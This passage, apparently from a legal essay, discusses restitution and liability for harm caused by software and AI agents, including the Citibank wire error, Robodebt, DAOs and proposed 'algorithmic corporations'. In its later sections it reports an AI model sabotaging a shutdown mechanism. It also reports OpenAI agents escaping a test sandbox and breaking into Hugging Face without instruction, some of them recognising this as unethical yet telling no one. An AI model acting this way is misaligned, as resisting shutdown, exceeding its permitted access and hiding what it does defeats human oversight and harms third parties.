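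Relying on the operator's assumption extends *Kelly* the least, but English law distinguishes mistakes from wrong predictions. In *Dextra Bank v Bank of Jamaica* (2001), a bank sent a cheque for nearly $3 million expecting a loan agreement to follow, and the Privy Council treated this as a misprediction, which was not enough for restitution. If the manager set up the program in January and it went wrong in June, the employee could argue that the manager had only mispredicted its behaviour. The company's best reply is that the manager was still tacitly assuming in June that the payments were right. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), a case about a trust, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a tacit assumption can be a mistake, although mere ignorance cannot.

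An operator may also know that one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and decide that checking them all would cost too much. Even if it has accepted the risk of error, it has not decided that the recipients of mistaken payments should keep the money, which Parke's exception requires.

Absence of consent is a better ground than mistake for the owner of the forty printers. The owner had never heard of the trader, so it made no mistake, but it also never agreed to part with its goods. If someone who agreed to a payment by mistake can recover it, someone who never agreed should have at least as good a claim. This ground is less convincing for the payroll company, which agreed to let the program make payments from its account.

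A court that asks whether a gain had a legal basis does not need to examine anyone's state of mind. German law generally takes this approach, and Canadian courts ask whether there was a "juristic reason" for the gain, whereas English judges have mostly worked from a list of grounds for restitution, such as mistake and duress. The legal-basis approach also explains why restitution does not remedy a bad bargain. If the trader's agent validly agrees to pay £12,000 too much for printers, the contract entitles the supplier to the money, so the trader has to challenge the contract first, as Quoine tried to do in *Quoine v B2C2*.

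For a simple overpayment, all three approaches lead to the same result, and a court would probably not need to choose between them.

### Money the recipient has already spent

Suppose the employee honestly believes that the extra £10,800 is a bonus and spends £4,000 of it on a holiday they would not otherwise have taken. They have a defence of change of position for £4,000 and must repay the other £6,800. The company bears the £4,000 loss, although the employee enjoyed the holiday, because repaying that money would leave the employee worse off than if the program had paid them correctly.

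The result depends on why they spent the money and what they have left:

| What the employee did with the £4,000 | Amount to repay |
|---|---|
| Took a holiday they would not otherwise have taken | £6,800 |
| Paid rent they would have paid anyway | £10,800 |
| Bought a motorbike, now worth £3,000, that they would not otherwise have bought | Probably £9,800 |
| Took the holiday after realising there had been a mistake | £10,800 |

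An employee who receives ten times their usual pay will struggle to persuade a judge that they suspected nothing. A defence is more likely to succeed when a program repeats a small error every month. Brooks received £1,108 too much over about seven years. When her dividends fell in 1948, she wrote to the bank to ask why, and Lynskey thought that somebody who knew the money was not hers would hardly have invited an inquiry.

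The bank lost its whole claim, even though Brooks's own figures suggested that £296 was unspent. Lynskey relied on estoppel, which stopped the bank from denying what it had told Brooks about her account. The House of Lords recognised the more flexible defence of change of position in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). In *Scottish Equitable v Derby* (2001), a pension company overpaid a man by about £172,000, and the Court of Appeal let him keep only the £9,662 he had spent on living a little better. Paying off his mortgage did not count, because he would have had to pay it eventually.

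These rules are generous to careless operators. A company that saves money by not checking its payments can generally recover those it made by mistake, except for what honest recipients have spent.

### Citibank's $894 million

In *Citibank v. Brigade*, people approved the mistaken payment. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and on 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *In re Citibank* (2022).

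The only way, or at least the easiest, to pay the interest through the bank's software was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The software sent every payment out of the bank by default, and staff had to fill in three fields to keep the principal in. The employee who entered the transaction filled in one, and the second employee and senior manager who checked it both believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but not the amount, and the second employee clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave.

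Three people had the same false belief about what the software was doing, so there was no doubt about whose mistake it was. If an AI agent had filled in the fields and the manager had approved its summary, Citibank could have relied on the manager's belief in the same way. The bank would have needed to argue about assumptions or consent only if nobody had approved anything.

The dispute was over whether the recipients had to return the money. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return roughly $500 million. New York law has an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if it did not induce the payment or have notice of the mistake. The creditor does not have to show that it spent the money. In the 2021 trial ruling, reproduced on Justia as *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, Judge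 Furman let the lenders keep the money. The payments matched their loans to the penny, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect a sophisticated bank of such an error.

The Second Circuit overturned that ruling because the loan was not due for another three years and the managers had notice of the mistake. Nobody had told them to expect an early repayment, Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and its loans were trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. One manager's employee had asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?", but none of the ten firms called Citibank or Revlon to check.

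Furman's reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI agent, because as people learn more about agents' errors, recipients have more reason to question an unexpected payment. But the exception could still hurt operators. If the trader's agent pays a genuine, overdue invoice when the trader had meant to hold back payment, a New York supplier who suspects nothing can probably keep the money.

### Robodebt

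The Australian government's Robodebt system automatically issued demands for money, which people paid. It used a fixed formula rather than AI, but no official chose or checked most of the individual demands.

Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight. From July 2015 the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging their A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gave A$1,000 for each, so the system flagged them as having unreported income and an overpayment.

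The system then sent welfare recipients a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If they could not produce enough evidence, such as payslips that might be years old, it sent another letter stating a debt, which the government could collect from their tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had continued to use the method even though about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected it by May 2017.

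A class action brought in November 2019 claimed in both unjust enrichment and negligence. The government conceded that it had gained at the expense of most claimants who had repaid something, so the parties argued about what made the gain unjust. The claimants' lawyers offered five reasons: the government had no lawful basis for the demands, people had mistakenly believed they owed the money, the supposed basis for paying had failed, the government had pressured them, and it had breached a duty of care.

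The case settled on the first day of trial, so Murphy only assessed its prospects. He thought the claim to repayment was strong, either because people had paid under a mistake of law or because of *Woolwich v Inland Revenue* (1992), in which the House of Lords held that a citizen can recover money a public authority demanded without legal power. The government argued that some people had really been overpaid and owed the money anyway. Murphy thought this defence weak, because the government could establish any real debt through the proper procedure instead of keeping money it had taken unlawfully.

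He thought the negligence claims were weak. He doubted that the government owed a duty of care, and restitution would already cover most of the losses. But restitution did not help roughly 52,000 people who had received unlawful demands and repaid nothing, because the government had no money of theirs to return, however frightened they had been.

In 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had recovered through averaging, and it had paid back A$707.9 million by the time of the settlement. It then agreed to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly for having had the use of people's money.

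A Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents about what officials had known. Two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million was for compensation. Justice Beach (2026) approved the agreement in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The additional payment was based on a different claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

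People who had repaid nothing could now either receive A$1,000 if they showed that a demand had caused them loss, or have their losses assessed individually. Claimants could seek up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, and some bereaved relatives could also claim. Restitution returned the money without proof that anyone knew the system was unlawful, but substantial compensation for the other harm came only after evidence emerged about particular officials.

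### Giving up the profits of a wrong

Through disgorgement, a claimant who proves a wrong can recover gains that never belonged to them. In *Olwell v Nye & Nissen* (1946), a company in Washington State took its neighbour's egg-washing machine out of storage and used it about once a week for three years. The owner lost very little because he wasn't using the machine, but he recovered part of what the company had saved in wages. Similarly, if the trader's agent broke into a rival's cloud account and ran its calculations there, the trader would gain by avoiding a computing bill, even if the rival had spare capacity.

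The amount can depend on what the defendant knew. Under section 51 of the American *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a conscious wrongdoer gives up its net profit, while others may owe only the market value of what they took. Suppose a trader's software agent copies a confidential customer list that would have cost £5,000 to license, and the trader makes £50,000 from it before learning where it came from. The trader might owe only £5,000. But under the *Restatement*, someone who acts despite a known risk of violating the claimant's rights is also a conscious wrongdoer. A trader that had already caught its agent copying such lists and left it running could owe the full £50,000.

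Public authorities can also seek profits, as California has done in its 2026 suit against OpenAI. They may also seek to have the software deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about the technology. In 2023 the Commission required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models connected with a facial-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

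*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* separates disgorgement orders based on how a company obtained its data from those based on how it used the resulting system. Orders about data follow the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong, whereas orders about use are closer to a product recall. The article argues that both often fail to achieve their purpose because many companies contribute to an AI system. Deleting one company's model may leave a supplier's gains untouched, or disable the products of customers who did nothing wrong.

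Deletion also lets the developer keep past profits. If a model cost $2 million to build and has earned $30 million, the developer loses the model but keeps the $30 million. The people it harmed receive nothing, much as under deodand law the families of people killed by locomotives received nothing.

### Taking the profit out of harmful algorithms

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2024), in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, would use unjust enrichment against social media companies. They argue that recommendation algorithms promote divisive and false content because it keeps people on the platform, which brings in more data and advertising revenue. It is often almost impossible to identify who has suffered from this, let alone by how much, but the company's gain is easier to find. They would let courts take that gain in three kinds of case:

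- personalisation that discriminates, such as showing job advertisements only to men
- promotion of extreme, divisive or false content that contributes to political violence or the erosion of democracy
- knowingly showing vulnerable groups content to which they are particularly susceptible.

The proposal suits software because it does not require anyone to have chosen a particular recommendation. The relevant gain is only the extra profit from the harmful feature. If a platform makes $500 million a year with its current algorithm and would make $470 million with a safer one, the gain is $30 million. Companies often test different versions of an algorithm on different users, so they may have the figures a court would need.

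The argument for restitution is strongest for discrimination, which is already illegal in areas such as jobs and housing. It is much weaker for divisive content. Much of that content is lawful, and in the United States the First Amendment often protects it, so a judge would have to explain why profiting from it is unjust. It is also unclear at whose expense the platform gained, because the money came from advertisers, not from people who never saw a job advertisement. Allowing restitution here would be a large change in the law, though Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan see it as a natural development.

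Even if a court accepted the claim, $30 million spread over 100 million users is 30 cents each. Nobody would sue individually for that, so enforcement would depend on class actions or public authorities.

### Losses that nobody gained from

When an AI agent causes harm, its user often gains much less than the victim loses. When the trader's agent broke into a rival's system to copy its prices, the rival spent £15,000 on investigation and repairs. If the information saved the trader £2 on each of 200 printers, the trader gained £400.

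Sometimes nobody gains. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and control of virtual computers. One agent disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret, but did not reliably delete the secret. Others used up computing resources to no purpose. A business whose agent did this would have to pay for the computing. The seller would have gained, but normally under a contract that entitled it to the money.

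A claimant could look for a less obvious gain, such as the money a developer saved by leaving out a safeguard. *Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution in Data Security Law* (Hu, 2023) turns to restitution for victims of data breaches, who rarely succeed in class actions. A company that neglects security has usually saved money by doing so, and the same could be true of a developer that omits a safeguard from its agent. But the saving would have to be at this claimant's expense, which is hard to show when the safeguard would have protected everyone who dealt with the agent. And if the developer saved $25,000 and the agent then caused a $5 million loss, an order to hand over the saving would cover only 0.5% of the loss.

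## Software with no identifiable owner, and proposals to make it a legal entity

Every claim discussed so far, in tort or in restitution, needs a defendant the claimant can name and serve with papers. The owner of the forty printers had one, because the carrier knew whose agent had sent the instruction. Suppose instead that the instruction came from an unfamiliar email address, through a server rented with cryptocurrency, and that the buyer's £8,000 went into an anonymous digital wallet. Presumably a person started the agent, but the printers' owner doesn't know who.

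### How the trail goes cold

Courts already have ways to identify unknown human wrongdoers. Since *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974), an English court can order a business that became mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to reveal who committed it. American claimants can sue a "John Doe" and subpoena records that would identify the defendant. These methods work if someone kept a record, and most commercial software agents run on servers that a known customer pays for.

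They work less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, alter and pass on. Investigators may recognise the model and identify its developer, but the developer does not know who is running the copy under investigation. If the copy starts further copies on other machines, even the person who launched the first may not know about them.

When several companies' models work together, the victim may be unable to tell which company is responsible. *Summers v. Tice* (1948) is of some help here. Two hunters carelessly fired at the same time and one of them hit Summers in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the other had done it. Both hunters had been careless, however, and if three companies' agents took part in a break-in but only one company had been careless, making all three pay would be harder to justify.

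Some programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, have no one in control. In 2020, the creators of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, gave up the power to change much of its code. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the government could not impose sanctions on the unchangeable programs as property, because nobody could own or control them. The court was interpreting a sanctions statute, so a victim might still bring a carelessness claim against the people who wrote and released such a program. But nobody could obey a court order to stop the program.

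### Finding the people behind a DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, makes decisions by a vote of its cryptocurrency token holders, and software carries out many of those decisions. Its founders often register no company, so a claimant has no obvious defendant. American courts have responded by applying the old law of partnership.

The first was *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. bZx ran software for lending and trading cryptocurrency. According to the complaint, a hacker emailed one of its developers a Word document containing malicious software in November 2021, obtained the developer's private key, and took about $55 million of users' money. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. They alleged that bZx had secured its operations on only one of the three blockchains it used,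 despite three hacks the year before.

A company called bZeroX controlled the software until August 2021, when it handed everything to the DAO and dissolved. One of its founders, Kyle Kistner, had said publicly that when regulators asked the company to comply, it could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community".

Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. The court held that the users had plausibly alleged a partnership, because token holders could vote on how to spend the DAO's treasury and could distribute it among themselves.

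On this reasoning, anyone who held a token was a partner, so someone with $20 worth of tokens could in theory owe $1.7 million. The court let the claim continue against Kistner and two investment firms because they had allegedly taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. It dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, the company that allegedly ran the trading platform when the hack happened, because nobody had alleged that it held tokens or shared in the partnership's management or profits.

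The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, pursued the same organisation over unlawful trading. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* notes that the CFTC's 2022 settlement with bZeroX and its founders treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. The day it announced the settlement, the CFTC sued the DAO's successor, Ooki DAO, serving the papers through the chat box and forum on Ooki's website. Nobody defended the case for the DAO. In June 2023, Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment holding that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *In Decentralized Finance, DAOs Are People Too*. He ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

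The CFTC's theory covered only token holders who voted. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to this in the earlier settlement. As Greenberg Traurig explains, a person who voted on an unrelated matter could become personally liable for the DAO's violations of trading law. A holder who voted for better security would then be worse off than one who did not vote. Judge Orrick did not have to decide which voters would pay, because the judgment was against the DAO.

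In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the theory that nobody was in charge of Lido. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency and earns fees from it. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss, and sued because Lido had never registered them as securities. Two of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos Islands, and nobody seemed to know where the third was.

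A company called Dolphin CL appeared and argued that Lido was only software, running without human management, and so could not be sued. Chhabria rejected this, because Lido had allegedly held votes, kept a treasury and hired more than 70 people. He then looked at what each of the investors had done:

| Investor | Alleged conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 10% of the tokens and guided Lido's development | Stayed in the case |
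| Andreessen Horowitz | Paid $70 million for tokens and said it would take part in governance | Stayed in the case |
| Dragonfly | Paid $25 million for tokens and voted to sell itself more | Stayed in the case |
| Robot Ventures | Bought tokens alongside others; Lido called it a strategic partner | Dismissed |

Samuels's theory was narrower than the one in *Sarcuni* because it covered only holders able to take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria did not decide who the partners were, saying the evidence might show that they were only the founders or everyone who held a token.

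All these rulings came early in the litigation or without a defence, so no court had tested the allegations. In the latest reported step in *Samuels*, in September 2025, the court found that any right to arbitrate had lapsed because nobody raised it soon enough (Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends, Rulings* (2025)). But the threat of liability may already affect behaviour. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys tokens on the open market could take on almost unlimited liability for old debts, and suggests that DAOs register as companies. Wyoming and Utah have passed statutes on how to classify DAOs, according to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*.

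These organisations were less autonomous than their name suggests. The judges could find people behind them because people were voting, hiring staff and hoping for profits. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) imagines DAOs whose voting members are AI agents that earn cryptocurrency and use it to pay for their own computing. If humans owned the tokens that the agents voted with, a court could probably treat those humans as the partners. If an agent kept its own earnings and nobody shared in them, there would be no co-owners, and partnership law would not apply.

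### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a harder case, set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents, which consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, every company involved denies responsibility, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

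Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part is "thin" identity, which ties each action by an AI system to a human principal. Banks must similarly check who their customers are so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. People who run agents have some reason to avoid being traced, even if they have done nothing wrong, because being hard to trace reduces their risk of being sued.

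"Thick" identity means identifying the AI agent itself as a stable unit with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish it. The argument for this draws on human employment. If a Wal-Mart employee planned to murder someone, the company might have no way to know, but the employee could choose not to do it, so it would be strange if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. Similarly, an AI agent may be the only one able to know what it is about to do.

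Punishing an agent requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one will not work either. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

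With software, it is often unclear which case applies. Seventeen copies of a model may work toward a shared goal, or each may try to complete the task itself. Developers can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when warned that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models may care about their copies. That is possible, but the warning may instead have made the situation resemble stories in which machines fight for survival.

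### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is to avoid deciding where one agent ends and to make the law deal with a new kind of company, which they call an algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would work roughly as follows:

1. Humans register the A-corp and disclose that they own it. A sale of their stake takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. They give an AI manager a secret digital key. The A-corp acts, in the eyes of the law, only when an action carries a certificate made with that key.
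3. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other agents. One might be able to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks the certificate against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.
5. The A-corp owns money and computing power, makes contracts, and can sue and be sued. If it loses a case, it pays from those assets.

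The first and fourth steps provide thin identity, while thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so a manager has good reason to share its key only with agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, the other agents will waste the A-corp's assets or expose it to lawsuits, and the A-corp will eventually run out of money. The A-corps that survive should then behave like single agents with consistent goals, without any official having to work out what those goals are.

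The proposal would suit the original printer case fairly well. The carrier would have checked the certificate before collecting anything. If the registry had listed the lots that the trader's agent could move, the instruction would have failed that check. If it had passed, the A-corp could not have argued that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, because anything done with the certificate would count as the A-corp's own act.

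Voluntary registration would do much less about the warehouse break-in. An agent that guesses an employee's password has no reason to show a certificate, and its login would look like the employee's. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary registration would not reach dishonest agents or accidents between strangers. They would eventually require agents that take significant actions to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. Companies that sell computing power are probably best placed to check, because even an agent using a stolen password has to run somewhere.

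### Electronic persons, partial capacity and the peculium

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in a 2018 open letter. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 thought the status unnecessary, because existing persons could bear the liability, and pointed out that an electronic person would need assets to pay anyone. In October 2020, the Parliament stated in its proposal for strict liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

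Some of the hostility came from the word "person". Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from human beings, whose rights the law recognises because of what they are. An A-corp would be a fictional person, so creating one would not imply that the software inside it had dignity or feelings.

In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed giving software a legal status between that of a tool and that of a company. German law already gives some beings only part of a person's legal capacity, such as an unborn child, who can inherit. Teubner would give software just enough capacity to make contracts for its principal and to commit wrongs for which the principal is liable. Respondeat superior requires such a wrong, and software cannot commit one under existing law. The software would own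 nothing, and the principal would pay all the damages. Where many interacting systems caused the harm and nobody could separate their contributions, Teubner suggested that the industry pay through a common fund.

Other writers, notably Ugo Pagallo, have looked to Roman law for a way to limit what the principal pays. A Roman slave could not own property, but a master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for the slave to trade with. If the slave incurred debts, creditors could generally claim from the master only up to the value of the fund, plus whatever the master had gained from the deal. The master could not reduce his liability by fraudulently withdrawing money from the fund. A "digital peculium" would be a sum that a user set aside to meet an agent's debts.

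The Roman limit on a master's liability would protect software users only against some contract claims. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master had to pay for it or hand the slave over to the victim. A slave could be sold, so handing one over gave the victim something of value, but a copy of a purchasing agent is worth almost nothing to the owner of the printers. Even for contracts, the master was liable in full if he had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of a shop. The trader put its agent in charge of purchasing, so a Roman court would probably not have limited the trader's liability.

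### An empty company

The most practical objection to A-corps is that they could let the real principal escape liability. Suppose the trader puts £3,000 into an A-corp and withdraws its profits every evening. When the agent misdirects the printers, their owner can recover only £3,000 of its £10,000 loss. Without the A-corp, a court that treated the instruction as the trader's own act would have made the trader pay the full £10,000.

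Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can disregard a company that is a sham or has too little capital, and make its owners pay personally. Courts have been reluctant to do this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian in New York. The taxi's owner had split his cabs among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. Another A-corp might cost less to create than another taxi company.

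Arbel and colleagues also argue that making the owner pay achieves little when the owner could not have prevented the harm. They overlook compensation for the victim and Shavell's point that liability affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. A trader that can lose only £3,000 has little reason to run fewer agents. They say they are "not dogmatists" about limited liability and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. A simpler solution would be to require each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could plausibly do.

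### Penalties and power

The theory also assumes that software will respond to a fine. Arbel and colleagues say that this does not depend on fear or desire, because an agent that pursues goals will avoid whatever obstructs those goals. In their online simulation, language models change their behaviour as the expected legal payoffs change. This is reasonable evidence that a model can take into account a penalty described to it. But an agent may finish its task in an hour, while a real judgment against its A-corp may take two years, and it is not obvious why a loss to the A-corp that late would influence the agent's behaviour.

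Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if an agent's aims differ from its human owner's, the owner may take the A-corp's assets and close it. The agent would then have little reason to protect those assets. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. It is unclear whether owners would agree to this, and regulators might not want them to.

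Bankruptcy is also a crude way to select for well-behaved A-corps. It removes an A-corp only after it has run out of money, when its last victims may go unpaid. It would favour A-corps that harm people without being caught over those that spend money on avoiding harm.

Some people object to letting software own property. Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime, and wanted to ban them. A more recent worry is that A-corps would gradually come to control much of the economy, or that an AI system would behave well only until it had enough resources to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere anyway, and that governments can tax or confiscate assets they can see. They add that A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to help stop one that turned against the legal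 order.

The point about visible assets is persuasive, at least when the alternative is agents with hidden wallets. The last argument depends on A-corps having different interests. If most of them ran on the same few models, they might share faults and fail to restrain one another. Voters could also find it hard to tax or close A-corps that hospitals and food suppliers had come to depend on.

### Registers, identifiers and compulsory insurance

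Most of the benefit of thin identity is available without creating a new legal person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to running AI systems so that people who deal with one can look up relevant information about it. A carrier could refuse any instruction that lacked an identifier traceable to a named operator. The operator would then be liable under ordinary law, with no fund or company to limit what it owed.

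An identifier helps a victim only if somebody has checked who is behind it. Xu wants agents to issue their own identities on a blockchain, without approval from a government or a human sponsor. Such an identity can prove that the same key signed two messages, but not who would pay for damage the agent caused. An agent with a bad record could also start again under a new key.

Xu considers three ways to pay for harm: a human sponsor who is fully liable, compulsory insurance, and cryptocurrency that the agent deposits as security. Xu recommends starting with sponsors and gradually moving to insurance and deposits. Liable sponsors would keep their agents under tight control, which is the objection to this option but seems closer to an argument for it. Deposits have the same weakness as an A-corp with little capital, because an agent that has deposited £500 can still lose £10,000 worth of printers.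 Xu would also let agents pledge their reputations, but this would not compensate a victim.

Compulsory insurance deals better with operators who have disappeared or have no money. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also asked the Commission to consider it, along with a register of robots and a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. Britain already has such a fund for road accidents, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund could pay the owner of the printers even if nobody discovered who launched the agent.

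Careful operators' premiums would then cover harm caused by operators who hide. Motorists accept the same arrangement for hit-and-run accidents, but those victims can usually show that a vehicle was involved. The victim of a computer intrusion may be unable to show whether the intruder was an AI agent or a human, so a fund for harm by AI would have to decide how much proof to require.

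## California's bar on blaming the AI and the 2026 suits over OpenAI's agents

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred companies that make or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI acted on its own. This is a simpler approach than creating a register or a new kind of legal entity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, and the resulting lawsuits may test how much the rule achieves.

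### The words of section 1714.46

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section provides that when a claimant alleges harm by AI that the defendant "developed, modified, or used", "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

If the forty printers had disappeared in California, the section would bind both the trader and the developer of its purchasing agent, but it might not bind a cloud company that only rented out the servers. The broad definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. A fixed formula like Robodebt's income averaging probably falls outside it, because it infers nothing.

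Under the section, a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. The wording is slightly odd, because an affirmative defence is one the defendant has to prove, such as consent, whereas a negligence claimant normally has to prove causation and foreseeability. The legislature presumably meant to keep the ordinary rules on causation and foreseeability.

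So the trader could not defend against the owner's claim by saying the agent chose the lot by itself. The trader could still argue that a check against its stock list would have missed the error, or that the warehouse was partly to blame for a misleading label.

### Does it change the law?

The bill's promoters mostly said it did not change the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analysed an earlier version, found no examples of a defendant succeeding with the defence. The one attempt it described, by Air Canada after its chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, failed. *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the Governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, called the bill a clarification that would treat AI like every other machine.

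The same letter warned that if courts allowed the defence, injured Californians would have no recourse, because AI has no insurance or bank account. That was a prediction about a defence no court had accepted. The Institute's point about legal costs is more convincing. A rich defendant could spend years litigating an untested argument, and a claimant who could not afford to wait might settle for less.

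Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI system did. The version they opposed did not list what defendants could still argue. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, Senate amendments removed the opposition.

The Institute also compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. But under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, a dog's owner is generally liable for a bite even if the owner was careful and the dog had never bitten anyone. Section 1714.46 does not create similar liability for careful owners of AI.

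Claimants must still establish every element of their claim after a defence is removed, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. If the trader and the developer were both careful, the owner's negligence claim would fail, even if the trader never mentioned the agent's autonomy.

Section 1714.46 could matter more for conversion, which requires an act by the defendant but not carelessness. The trader's best argument there is that it never sent the printers. The owner would reply that the section forbids this argument. The trader could answer that it is not raising a defence, only pointing out that the owner has not proved the trader acted.

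The committee's remark about elements supports the trader. But a defendant who says "the AI did it" is nearly always denying that they did something themselves, so the section would forbid almost nothing if it allowed all such denials. On the owner's reading, the agent's instruction would in effect count as the trader's own act, and the owner would recover the full £10,000. That would change the law for torts of this kind, even if the section only restates the law of negligence.

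The section also cannot change what a claimant must prove under a federal statute. For example, a developer could still rely on the volitional-conduct rule in a copyright case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Agents running on these models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human had instructed them to do this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later.

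According to the state's complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages with one another, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions. The agents obtained confidential information and extensive control over Hugging Face's systems. The research nonprofit METR published an independent report in August. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its finding that some agents, in their reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but they did not try to alert anyone.

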